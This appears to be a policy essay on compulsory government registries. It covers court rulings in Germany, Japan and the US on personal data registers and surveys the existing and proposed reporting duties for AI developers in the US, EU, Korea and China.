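A linked register is reliable only if people report what happens to them. In 2010 a nationwide review in Japan found that the registers still listed 234,354 people born before 1910 whose whereabouts nobody could confirm. Many had probably died decades earlier without anyone reporting it. They were only about 0.2% of the people on the registers and made no significant difference to official figures on population or life expectancy. But each was legally alive, and an heir can't get proof of a death from a register that doesn't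 record it.

Land records went wrong in a similar way. According to Osaka's *相続登記の申請義務化についてのQ＆A*, about two thirds of the land in Japan whose owner can't be identified is thought to be in that state because heirs never registered their inheritance. Registration used to be voluntary, and heirs had few reasons to pay for it if the land was worth little and hard to sell. The koseki could show who the heirs were, but being listed in it didn't oblige them to update the land registry.

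The state suffered more from this than many of the heirs did, because land without a known owner holds up public works and disaster prevention. On 1 April 2024, a month after the new certificate service began, Japan made registration compulsory. Heirs now generally have three years to register after learning that they have inherited property, and may have to pay up to 100,000 yen if they miss the deadline without good reason. The new service does help with this duty, as the ministry advertised, but part of its benefit is therefore to ease a task that the state has only just imposed.

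## What limits have courts set on compulsory registries, and do they protect companies?

Courts have mostly let governments keep compulsory records of named people, so long as the law controls what officials do with them. German opponents of registries still rely on a 1983 judgment in which the constitutional court allowed a national census but stopped officials from using the answers to correct their resident registers. The highest courts of Japan and the United States have accepted central databases under less strict conditions. These rulings do little to protect companies, since judges based them on the protection of private life. However, two charities defeated a reporting duty in California because it exposed their donors.

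### The German census judgment

West Germany planned a census for 1983, its first since 1970. Everyone had to answer or risk a fine. The form asked for people's names, addresses, religious membership, main source of income, education, workplace and commuting time. Tenants also had to give their rent. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) acknowledged that the plan worried even law-abiding people who accepted that a government needs statistics.

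The complainants' more specific arguments failed. Religious freedom normally includes the freedom to keep one's religion to oneself, but the German constitution makes an exception for official statistics. The right to an inviolable home stops officials from entering it but doesn't prevent them from asking about the rent. Freedom of expression protects opinions, and the census asked only for facts. The remaining argument rested on the general right of personality, which the court derives from human dignity and the freedom to develop as a person.

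The court thought computers had changed what this right had to cover. Assembling what the state knew about somebody took work when officials kept paper files. A computer can store the same facts indefinitely, find them within seconds and combine them with data from other sources into a nearly complete profile. The person in the profile can't easily check whether it is accurate or control who uses it. So the court recognized a right to informational self-determination, under which people may, in principle, decide for themselves on the disclosure and use of their personal data.

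One consequence was that no personal data could count as insignificant any longer. Whether a fact is sensitive depends on what somebody can combine it with and how they want to use it. A street address reveals little until somebody compares it with a list of prisons or psychiatric clinics. Japanese employers similarly checked applicants' registered domiciles against lists of former outcast districts.

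The court was also concerned about people whose data nobody ever misuses. It reasoned that someone who can't tell what the authorities know about them will try not to stand out. If they expect officials to record who attends a demonstration or joins a citizens' initiative, they may stay away, giving up a constitutional right that nobody has forbidden them to use. The court considered this a loss to everyone, because a democracy needs people who take part. This prediction about behaviour is plausible, but the court didn't estimate how many people would stay away, and it is hard to say how much weight the prediction should carry against a registry with a clear benefit.

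Because people live among others, the state can restrict their right to control their data for an overriding public interest. It must do so through a law that citizens can understand, take no more than it needs, and provide safeguards against abuse.

How strict these conditions are depends on what the data is for. If officials will use it to make decisions about the person, such as assessing taxes or benefits, the law must state precisely what each item is for, and officials may not stockpile the data for purposes not yet decided. A statistical survey can't specify every use in advance, because nobody knows everything planners will later want to find out. The court therefore let the census serve many purposes, but required officials to keep the answers confidential, delete names and addresses early and anonymize the rest as soon as they could.

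The court upheld the census questions on these terms. It accepted the legislators' view that voluntary sample surveys still contained too many errors to replace a full count, but told them to reconsider as methods improved. It also rejected the alternative of taking the answers from existing records, because that would have meant linking records about the same person across many offices, which the court did not consider less intrusive.

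The court did require more safeguards before the census could begin. The state had to tell people their rights in writing, including which questions were voluntary. Census takers could not work close to their own homes, where they might learn private details about their neighbours. Names, addresses and identification numbers had to stay separate from the other answers until officials deleted them, under the supervision of a data protection officer.

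### Why the court stopped the transfer to the registration offices

The Census Act would have let municipalities compare some of the answers with their resident registers and correct the registers. Suppose a woman registered in Bremen told the census that she lived mainly in Hamburg. An official in Hamburg could have added her to the city's register. Registration offices had to pass data on to other authorities, so her new address would then have gone to offices she could not have identified when she filled in the form.

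The Act forbade officials to use the answers against the person who gave them, but the court found this insufficient. The Act combined two incompatible purposes, since statisticians need honest answers and have no interest in who gave them, while registration officers want to know who gave each one. People who suspect that their answers will reach other offices may also lie, which makes the statistics less accurate.

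The court struck down two other transfers because the Act didn't make clear what the recipients could do with the data. One would have sent individual records to federal and state ministries, the other to municipalities for planning. The records would have omitted names but included enough other detail for a recipient to identify most of the people in them. The court did allow researchers to receive individual records without names or addresses, reasoning that researchers are generally not interested in who a particular person is.

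So the court objected to where the data would go after collection, and hardly at all to the questions. Its judgment supports tight rules on the use of registry data much better than it supports a ban on collecting it.

### Five tests for a compulsory registry

The court did not write a checklist, but its requirements come down to five questions that one can ask of any registry:

1. Purpose: does the law state precisely what officials may use each item for? The court ruled out collecting data on named people for purposes still to be decided.
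2. Necessity: do officials need this item for that purpose, or would less data, or anonymous data, do? The court required the data to be both suitable and necessary for the aim.
3. Linkage: what could somebody learn by combining the item with other records? The court said that nobody can judge an item's importance without knowing this.
4. Access: who can see the data, and does the law stop them from passing it on or using it for something else? The court wanted this protection to apply even when one authority asks another for help.
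5. Deletion and oversight: when must officials delete the data, and which independent body checks that they do? The court thought independent oversight especially important because citizens can't see what happens inside a computer system.

The plan to correct the resident registers did worst on the tests of purpose and access. The census did well on most of the tests once the court had added its safeguards, but it was held to the looser purpose rule that applies to statistics. That looser rule would not cover a registry that officials consult to supervise named people or firms.

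### Courts that accepted central databases

Under a 1999 law, Japan connected its municipal resident registers in a national network called Juki Net. The network carries each resident's name, date of birth, sex and address, an eleven-digit code, and a record of changes such as a move. Municipalities send this information to their prefectures, which send it on to a national server. By April 2005, officials could use the information for 275 kinds of administrative task.

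Residents in several places sued, and the lower courts reached different conclusions. On 30 November 2006 the Osaka High Court ordered a municipality to delete the codes of residents who objected. On 11 December 2006 another court overturned, on appeal, a ruling in favour of residents from Kanazawa.

The Osaka judges reasoned much as the German court had. They accepted that a name or an address is not very confidential, but thought it could still threaten a person's private life, depending on how officials handled it. They worried most about data-matching, in which an official uses the code to combine everything that different offices hold on one person. The law on the network banned this. But Japan's general law on government data let agencies change the purpose for which they held information, and the judges thought this made the ban ineffective.

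The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the relationship between the act of an administrative organ* (2008) overturned the Osaka decision. The justices recognised a freedom not to have one's personal information disclosed to third parties or published without good reason, but found that the network didn't violate it. People routinely have to give others their name and address, and municipalities had kept the same information before the network existed. The justices also held that the network's own ban on data-matching took priority over the general law. Officials who broke the ban faced disciplinary action, and those who collected confidential documents to match data could face criminal charges. No organisation had the power to combine all the personal information that the 275 tasks involved.

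The two courts in Japan disagreed mainly about how far to trust a legal prohibition. The Supreme Court's position is reasonable while the prohibition stands, but if a later parliament repeals it, the code that makes data-matching easy will still be there. The Supreme Court also gave weight to the data being ordinary, which the German court had refused to do. The German court has the better argument on this point, because a list of ordinary facts with a unique code attached is what someone would need to link more revealing facts.

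The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whalen v. Roe* (1977) concerned a more sensitive database. Under a 1972 law, New York kept a central computer file of everyone prescribed certain drugs that also had an illegal market, including methadone and amphetamines. Doctors wrote these prescriptions on triplicate forms, and one copy, with the patient's name, address and age, went to the state health department, which received about 100,000 a month.

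The department kept the forms in a vault for five years and then destroyed them. A locked wire fence and an alarm protected the room where they arrived, and staff ran the computer offline so that nobody could read the data from outside the computer room. Only 17 employees and 24 investigators who could look into overdispensing had access to the files. Anyone who deliberately revealed a patient's identity could go to prison for a year.

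Patients and doctors sued anyway. Two parents testified that they feared the file would mark their children as drug addicts, and one child had stopped taking the medicine. One adult patient now got his drugs in another state. The trial court sided with the plaintiffs because New York couldn't show that it needed the names. In the first twenty months, officials had used the computerised data in only two investigations of patients suspected of overuse, or about one for every million forms at 100,000 forms a month.

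The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision, holding that New York did not have to prove that the names were necessary. The state could reasonably expect the file to deter some abuse and help detect more, and the legislature could end the experiment if it failed. The justices accepted that fear of the file had led some people to avoid their medicine, but noted that prescriptions had continued at 100,000 a month. They added that California and Illinois ran similar systems, and that a state commission had found no invasion of a patient's privacy in either.

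New York's file would do well on the German tests of access and deletion but badly on necessity, a test the American justices largely declined to apply. Their opinion acknowledged the threat to privacy from large computerised collections, and left open what would happen if a state leaked such data or guarded it less carefully. Justice Brennan added that central storage vastly increased the potential for abuse, and that later developments might show a need to curb the technology. Justice Stewart replied that the constitution contains no general right to privacy. Later critics of central databases can quote Brennan, but he was giving only his own view, in a case that the registry's challengers lost.

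### One identification number for fifty registers

In 1983 the court found that the census could not produce personality profiles, but warned that it might have decided otherwise if officials could link the answers to other authorities' files, for instance through a uniform personal identifier. Germans are still arguing about that warning.

In March 2021 Germany passed a law that turned the tax number, which every taxpayer has, into an identifier of roughly this kind. The government's plan to link public registers depends on it. *Verwendung der Steueridentifikationsnummer nach dem Identifikationsnummerngesetz* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the law adds the number to 50 registers, including pension accounts, health insurers' membership lists and files on people who receive unemployment or housing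 benefits. The country has more than 350 registers and administrative databases.

The Humanistische Union, a German civil rights organisation, announced in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen das Registermodernisierungsgesetz* (2021) that it would challenge the law in the constitutional court. It argues that the number lets the state gather everything it holds about a person, from criminal convictions to family ties and health data, and that the 1983 judgment banned such a number. In *Verwaltungsmodernisierung und Datenschutz sind kein Widerspruch*, it says it warned of this when the government introduced the tax number in 2007. It agrees that German offices badly need modernising, but wants a method that doesn't depend on a single number.

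In 1983 the court ruled out comprehensive profiles and mentioned a uniform identifier as something that would make them possible, so calling the passage a ban on such identifiers goes a little too far. A defender of the 2021 law can argue that a number which only confirms that two records belong to the same person doesn't create a profile unless somebody is allowed to collect the records.

Much therefore depends on the limits in the law. An early draft didn't clearly rule out other uses of the number, including by private companies. Parliament rewrote it, and offices can now use the number only to provide certain online public services, with a legal basis or the person's consent, and for a census compiled from registers. The research service thinks this wording meets the constitutional requirement to state purposes precisely. People can also use an online tool, the *Datenschutzcockpit*, to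 see how public bodies have processed their data. The tool doesn't cover the private bodies that can use the number, but the service cites a legal scholar, Botta, who wants it to.

Germany's social insurers are already pressing to widen the purposes. In November 2025, less than five years after parliament set the limits, they jointly asked for a broader right to use the number, because the existing right may not cover steps such as signing up for an online portal or checking the quality of their own data. These requests are sensible, as requests usually are when function creep begins.

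The complaint has not stopped the government from introducing the number. The provisions on the number in the resident registration law took effect on 1 May 2026, according to a notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the country's official law gazette (*Bekanntmachung über das Vorliegen der technischen Voraussetzungen für die Verarbeitung der Identifikationsnummer*, 2026). If the constitutional court rejected the number now, officials would have to remove it from registers that already use it.

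### Do companies have a private life?

The German census also covered businesses. Every workplace outside agriculture had to report what it did, when it had started, its total wages for the previous year and how many people it employed, including how many were women, part-timers or foreigners. The constitutional court upheld these questions along with the others. Its reasons for protecting people don't fit a company very well, because it derived the right from human dignity and defined personal data as information about an identifiable individual. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is similarly limited, since its full title refers to the protection of natural persons, meaning human beings.

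American judges have also given businesses little help against rules that merely seem pointless. In *Whalen* the Supreme Court recalled that it had struck down a limit on bakers' working hours as unnecessary in *Lochner v. New York*, and said that it no longer decides cases that way. The doctors who sued alongside the patients also lost. The court called their complaint about their own paperwork frivolous and said their other argument was no stronger than their patients'. An AI developer who objected to a report only because it was useless would probably get a similar answer.

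Legislators have often protected businesses where constitutions don't. The German Census Act allowed officials to share many of the answers more widely, but not people's religion or companies' wage totals. A single sentence of New York's prescription law forbade officials to reveal a patient's identity, a trade secret, a manufacturing process or a formula. A law on AI reporting could easily include a similar clause, and developers have good reason to want one, since rivals could learn a lot from the details of their training runs. But trade secrets are worth protecting because they are worth money, so if one leaks from a registry, a court can at least try to estimate the company's loss. It is much harder to compensate someone whose neighbours have found out about their methadone prescription.

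There is a strong case for treating companies differently from people. A company has commercial secrets and, in the United States, free speech rights, but it has no family, religion or illness to keep private. The German court feared that people would avoid demonstrations if they thought someone was keeping a record, but rules that let a regulator watch companies are often meant to make them more cautious.

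Some AI developers are individuals or small informal groups. A student who trains a model on rented chips, or three friends who publish one under their own names, would appear in a registry as people, perhaps with a home address. A high reporting threshold would leave most of them out, but a registry without one would contain personal data from the start.

Records about a company can also reveal information about the people in it. If a firm with one employee reports its total wages, it has reported that employee's salary. If it has one foreign worker, anybody who knows the firm can learn something about that worker from the number of foreign staff. At an AI company of any size, a report that named the few people with access to a model would identify them, and might interest a foreign intelligence service. Customer lists raise the same problem for many more people.

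These two problems mean that somebody has to check which lines of a proposed reporting form describe a person, but they don't show that a company has a right to privacy of its own. The lines that describe a person need the full protection of the five tests. The tests are still sensible questions to ask about the other lines, but a legislator can accept weaker answers.

### The charities that beat a state registry

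American organisations have had more success in court when a report would reveal who supports them. The leading recent case concerned a registry much like those governments might set up for AI. The state required every organisation of a certain kind to file information in advance and promised to keep it confidential, but failed to.

Charities that raise money in California must register with the state's attorney general and renew the registration each year. The renewal had to include Schedule B, a federal tax form. The trial court in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Kamala Harris* explained that the form gave the name and address of everyone in the country who had donated more than $5,000 to the charity in a tax year.

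Two conservative groups, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, had renewed their registrations since 2001 without giving their donors' names. The state took no action for years, but in 2010 it began to enforce the rule more strictly, and eventually it threatened to fine the groups and suspend their registrations. According to *Divided court invalidates California donor disclosure rules* (Howe, 2021), the court battle began in 2014. The groups argued that people would give less if the state had their names, and that donors might face reprisals.

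The evidence at the trials showed that California's investigators hardly used the forms to detect fraud, and the trial judge could not find one concrete case in which having a form before an investigation began had helped. State law required officials to keep the forms confidential, but Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) recounts that errors in the attorney general's office had put some of them online. Nearly 1,800 were found on the registry's public website. Some had been there since at least 2012, and 38 were discovered on the eve of a trial.

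An appeals court sided with California, finding that collecting the forms in advance made investigations more efficient and that donors would suffer little if the forms stayed confidential. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021).

Chief Justice Roberts started from a 1958 case in which Alabama had demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The court recognised in that case that forcing a group to name its members can suppress it as effectively as other kinds of government action. Roberts also relied on a 1960 case about an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organisation they belonged to or gave money to. Arkansas had a legitimate interest in whether its teachers were fit to teach, but it could have found out in a less sweeping way. The court concluded from these cases that a duty to disclose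 such ties must be *narrowly tailored*, meaning that it must fit the government's aim closely but need not be the least intrusive method available.

California had a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but its rule did not fit that purpose. The state collected donors' names from every charity and did not use them to start investigations. If it suspected a particular charity, it could ask for the form in an audit letter or demand it with a subpoena. California replied that a request might warn a dishonest charity, which could then destroy evidence. This is a serious argument, and it would apply to AI developers as well. But the trial evidence didn't show that targeted requests worked any worse, and the court was not willing to burden donors for administrative convenience.

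The court held that California's rule would be invalid even if the forms never reached the public, because donors may also fear what the state itself will do with their names. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021) points out that the federal tax authority collected the same information. Officials often argue that a new database does no harm when another office already has the data, but the court rejected that argument here.

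The charities had support from across the political spectrum. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the American Civil Liberties Union*, which the NAACP's legal defence fund also signed, supported the two conservative groups. Alabama's demand for the NAACP's membership list in the 1950s is a reason to object to lists of donors, whoever the donors are.

Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Breyer and Kagan. According to Vile (2021), in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, she argued that the forms did help the state detect fraud and improper loans. She also doubted that the court should have struck down the rule for every charity, since some donors are happy for their gifts to be public. Gryboski (2021), in *Supreme Court rules that California can't force nonprofits to disclose private donors'*, quotes her warning that organisations could now escape their reporting duties by vaguely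 citing privacy concerns. Howe quotes her view that the ruling "marks reporting and disclosure requirements with a bull's-eye".

An AI company might well try this, but it would have trouble if the report were about its own technology. The majority's argument depends on the link between a named person and a cause, and neither the number of operations in a training run nor the address of a data centre reveals anybody's politics. A nonprofit AI laboratory that had to name its donors would have a much stronger case, at least if it also campaigned on public questions. A company that had to list its customers might too, if they included campaign groups, though courts have separate rules for customer records.

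In *Whalen* in 1977, the Supreme Court let New York collect patients' names on the chance that they would be useful, but in 2021 it would not let California collect donors' names after a trial had shown that they were mostly not useful. A footnote in *Whalen* contains an explanation. The NAACP cases protect people who join together to advance ideas, and the NAACP had shown that its members had suffered when their names came out. Patients could not claim the same anonymity. American constitutional law therefore protects a list of political donors better than a list of people who take methadone, although many people would mind being on the methadone list much more.

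New York also collected the donor forms. It stopped in 2021 because of the ruling but kept the forms it already had. According to *New York Attorney General's Office Admits It Leaked Private Donor Information*, by Philanthropy Roundtable, which campaigns for donors' privacy, the public learned that the state had kept them only after donor information from them leaked. The attorney general's office has also admitted that a clerical error put a small number of charities' forms on its public website for a time, but it has not said which charities or when.

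## What must AI developers already report to governments?

AI developers report much less than a comprehensive registry would record. The European Union requires companies to notify it of models that took a great deal of computation to train. California, New York and South Korea use training compute to decide which developers must give them safety information. None of these laws requires companies to routinely report where they keep their model weights or what individual users do. A 2023 US order came closest to a rule on weights, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

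### The American rules of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mostly of biological sequences such as DNA. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 400 billion weights would reach the higher threshold after about 42 trillion tokens.

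Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

A company could report that it alone held a model's weights without listing its data centres. But the order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre. At that rate, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, though real clusters take longer. An official with both reports could have made a fair guess at where the largest models were.

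The order came closest to a personal registry in its section on foreign customers. American cloud companies would have had to tell the government about any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that hackers could use. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would also have had to check the identity of every foreign customer who opened an account, and keep the customer's name, address, payment details and the internet addresses from which they logged in. The resellers would have held these records themselves. The reports on training runs would have identified the customer to the government, but few private individuals could afford to train a model of that size.

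Commerce first sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were building such models. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the department about any training run above 10²⁶ operations or any large cluster, including those planned for the next six months. The department would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

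The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The paperwork would not have been a serious burden for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

The proposal had mixed results on the five tests drawn from the German census judgment. It did fairly well on access because the law it relied on, the Defense Production Act, forbids officials to publish what companies submit. However, the president can lift this protection by finding that secrecy would harm the national defence. Congress lifted the confidentiality of census answers on similar grounds in 1942.

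The register did worse at limiting its purpose. The department wanted to know whether arms manufacturers could get the models they needed, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what foreign adversaries might do with them. It also reserved the right to ask about matters it had not listed, and it set no date for deleting the answers. Such loose drafting would be alarming in a register of citizens, but in a register of at most 15 large companies it mainly puts trade secrets at risk.

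President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It had imposed reporting requirements on large laboratories such as Google and OpenAI (Frazier, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*). The department has not issued a final version of its rule, so the quarterly reports never began. Congress had not written the duty into law, so Trump could end it with a signature. A later president could revive it just as quickly if the Defense Production Act were still in force.

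### What the European Union collects

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. A model with 70 billion weights would exceed the threshold if it were trained on 25 trillion tokens.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold presents a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, so the two weeks may start before training does. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, in practice the compute figure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission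 decides. The Commission can also designate a model as presenting a systemic risk when nobody has notified it of the model.

Developers send these notifications through the European Commission's confidential EU SEND platform. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets. The public can therefore learn that a model is on the list without learning how much computation went into it.

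Developers must also keep a technical file on each model. According to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Annex XI*, it covers the number of operations used in training, how long training took, the energy consumed, and where the data came from. Developers hand over the file only if the Commission asks. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* reproduces this power, which also covers any additional information the Commission needs to check that a developer is obeying the Act.

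Developers of systemic-risk models must protect them against theft, so the Commission could presumably use this power to ask a company where it keeps its weights. It would then be questioning one company and stating its reason, as the US Supreme Court thought California should have done with its charities.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office can evaluate a model itself and, according to the Commission's *Article 92*, obtain access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission says it still prefers a "technical compliance dialogue", in which the office and the developer resolve problems together.

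The EU AI Office may prefer talking partly because it is short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget too small for the work ahead, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. This matters for the test of necessity, because collecting reports that nobody has time to read serves little purpose, and the office still has to keep them safe.

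### California and New York

American states have mostly asked developers to publish information rather than file it with the government. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, finds that the state bills and the EU's code of practice share one central duty, which is that developers must write a safety framework and publish at least a redacted version. The framework sets out the severe harms a developer's models might cause and how the developer will prevent them.

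California's version, S.B. 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Besides publishing a framework, these large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

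S.B. 53 bases its reporting requirements on how much compute a developer uses, but doesn't require the developer to state the amount. The state also learns very little about model weights. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company whose weights were quietly copied might have nothing to report. An incident report could concern something a particular user did, but it must give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, so the developer can normally leave out the user's name.

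New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the largest will have to file a statement identifying themselves with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Legislators passed these laws after stronger proposals were vetoed or weakened. S.B. 1047, an earlier California bill, would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS notes that earlier versions of both S.B. 53 and RAISE required outside evaluators, but the final laws do not. Illinois has since approved a bill, S.B. 315, that does require them.

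Even the weaker laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a national law that would override them.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

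China's filing requirement depends on what an algorithm does rather than on compute. According to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), China announced the requirement in 2021 and widened it in 2022 and 2023. It covers algorithms that generate content or that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within 10 days of publication, the provider must give its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm, and an assessment of its own system. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, publishes basic details of the filings.

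Generative AI services that could sway opinion must also pass a security assessment, and the rules require their output to uphold "core socialist values". The filing describes the company and its product, while separate real-name rules make services identify their users. A government can use this sort of registry to control speech even if it contains no users' names, because once the government knows which company runs a chatbot, it can tell the company what the chatbot may say.

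A registry of companies can still threaten civil liberties, depending largely on what the authority can do to the companies listed. Britain, for instance, once controlled printing partly by limiting who could own a press, and didn't need a list of readers to do it.

### The voluntary American framework

The American government returned to the subject after the AI company Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Agencies decide which models qualify by testing their hacking ability with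 a classified benchmark, and do not consider compute.

Taking part is voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people in the discussions wanted to make it compulsory but the president's adviser David Sacks secured the voluntary version. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

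Ten days later the government used its export control powers to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions...* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July and calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company deciding whether to show the government a new model now has to consider that officials might block its release, whatever the June order says about licences.

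The voluntary framework shares some weaknesses with a compulsory registry. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems because they would hold sensitive details of so many models. It adds that the government will miss what it hopes to find if major developers decline to take part. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the framework works, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

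Several proposals in Congress would make some of this compulsory. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, goes furthest because it would let the Energy Department demand model weights from developers of the largest models. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

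The table shows how little of the three kinds of information these rules cover.

| Rule | Trigger | Which of the three kinds | Recipient | Public or confidential | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and Commerce proposal of 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ per second | Compute; who possesses the weights; identity of some foreign cloud customers | Commerce Department | Confidential | Order revoked January 2025; no final rule |
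| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Compute; possibly location of weights on request | Commission's AI Office | Filing confidential, list of models public | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California S.B. 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | None routinely | Office of Emergency Services | Framework public, incident reports confidential | In force |
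| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | None routinely | Department of Financial Services | Framework public | Applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations | None clearly required | Science ministry | Filed with the ministry | In force; fines suspended |
| China's filing system | Ability to generate content or influence opinion | None in the filing | Cyberspace Administration | Basic details public | In force |
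| US order of June 2026 | Hacking ability, by classified test | None required; access to the model | Federal security agencies | Confidential | Voluntary |
| Bills in Congress | Varies | Weights on demand, in one Senate bill | Varies | Varies | Not passed |

### Registration without a licence

Some researchers think governments should ask for more than this. McKernon and colleagues propose that each country keep a registry of its most capable models. Developers would have to enter a model before deploying it and check the entry twice a year. The entry would include:

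- who developed the model, what it is for, and whether the weights are open to the public
- its size, its general design, and the compute used in training and afterwards
- the amount, type and origin of the training data, and general information about the hardware
- the results of any tests, the security measures, and how the developer monitors the model after release.

Training compute is the only one of the three kinds of information that the registry would record in full. The registry would record how a developer protects its model, but not where each copy is. It would also record how the developer monitors use of the model, but not data about the people using it.

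The proposal's case for a registry rests largely on comparisons with other industries. In the United States, food businesses must register their premises. The EU requires chemical companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous substances must also tell the government who has access to those substances, and officials run background checks on key people. McKernon and colleagues don't propose background checks for AI, but the example shows that a register of organisations can end up holding sensitive information about their staff.

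Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, who all worked on the 2024 proposal, had argued for a national registry in 2023. Under that earlier plan, too, developers would give a government office details of their large models in confidence. The three presented registration as a first step, so that officials would know what models existed before anyone decided whether some needed a licence.

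A licence determines in advance who may do something, whereas registration only records who is doing it. McKernon and colleagues distinguish the two because they think nobody yet knows what a good licence should require. Tests for dangerous capabilities and standards for securing models are still immature. A government that required them now might delay useful products to enforce practices that turn out not to work. Licensing would also cost governments and developers more than registration, and the industry would resist it more.

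This is a sensible argument, but registration may soon turn into licensing. Under the proposal, businesses that use a frontier model would have to verify that it is registered, and developers who failed to register would be fined a share of their turnover. Officials could therefore keep a model off the market if they had the power to refuse or suspend its entry, as California threatened to do with the charities. The registry would remain only a record if they had to accept any complete form.

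The proposal is also vague about what officials would eventually do with the information. It says the registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but then lists measures the registry could make possible, including licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off switches. Some of these may be good ideas, but one of the registry's stated purposes is to help governments develop new regulation, and almost any question about a model could serve that purpose. The German court's rule against collecting data for undecided uses protects people rather than companies, so the better objection here is practical. Developers who expect their answers to lead to unspecified new rules have a reason to say as little as possible.

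McKernon and colleagues also recognise that a leak could reveal a company's trade secrets or help somebody reckless train a similar model. They therefore want governments to run the registry mostly by themselves, keep it "pragmatically confidential", and leave out any item that doesn't clearly serve one of the registry's purposes. That last rule would be a strong safeguard if legislators adopted a narrower list of purposes.

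### Registers of the AI that governments use

Registration can also help citizens watch the state. New York City began an early register under a 2019 mayoral order. It covers tools based on complex data analysis that city agencies use to support decisions affecting the public. McKernon and colleagues report that the first entries gave each tool's name, agency, purpose, function and date of first use. Later entries also described the tool's training data and recorded whether it stored identifying information.

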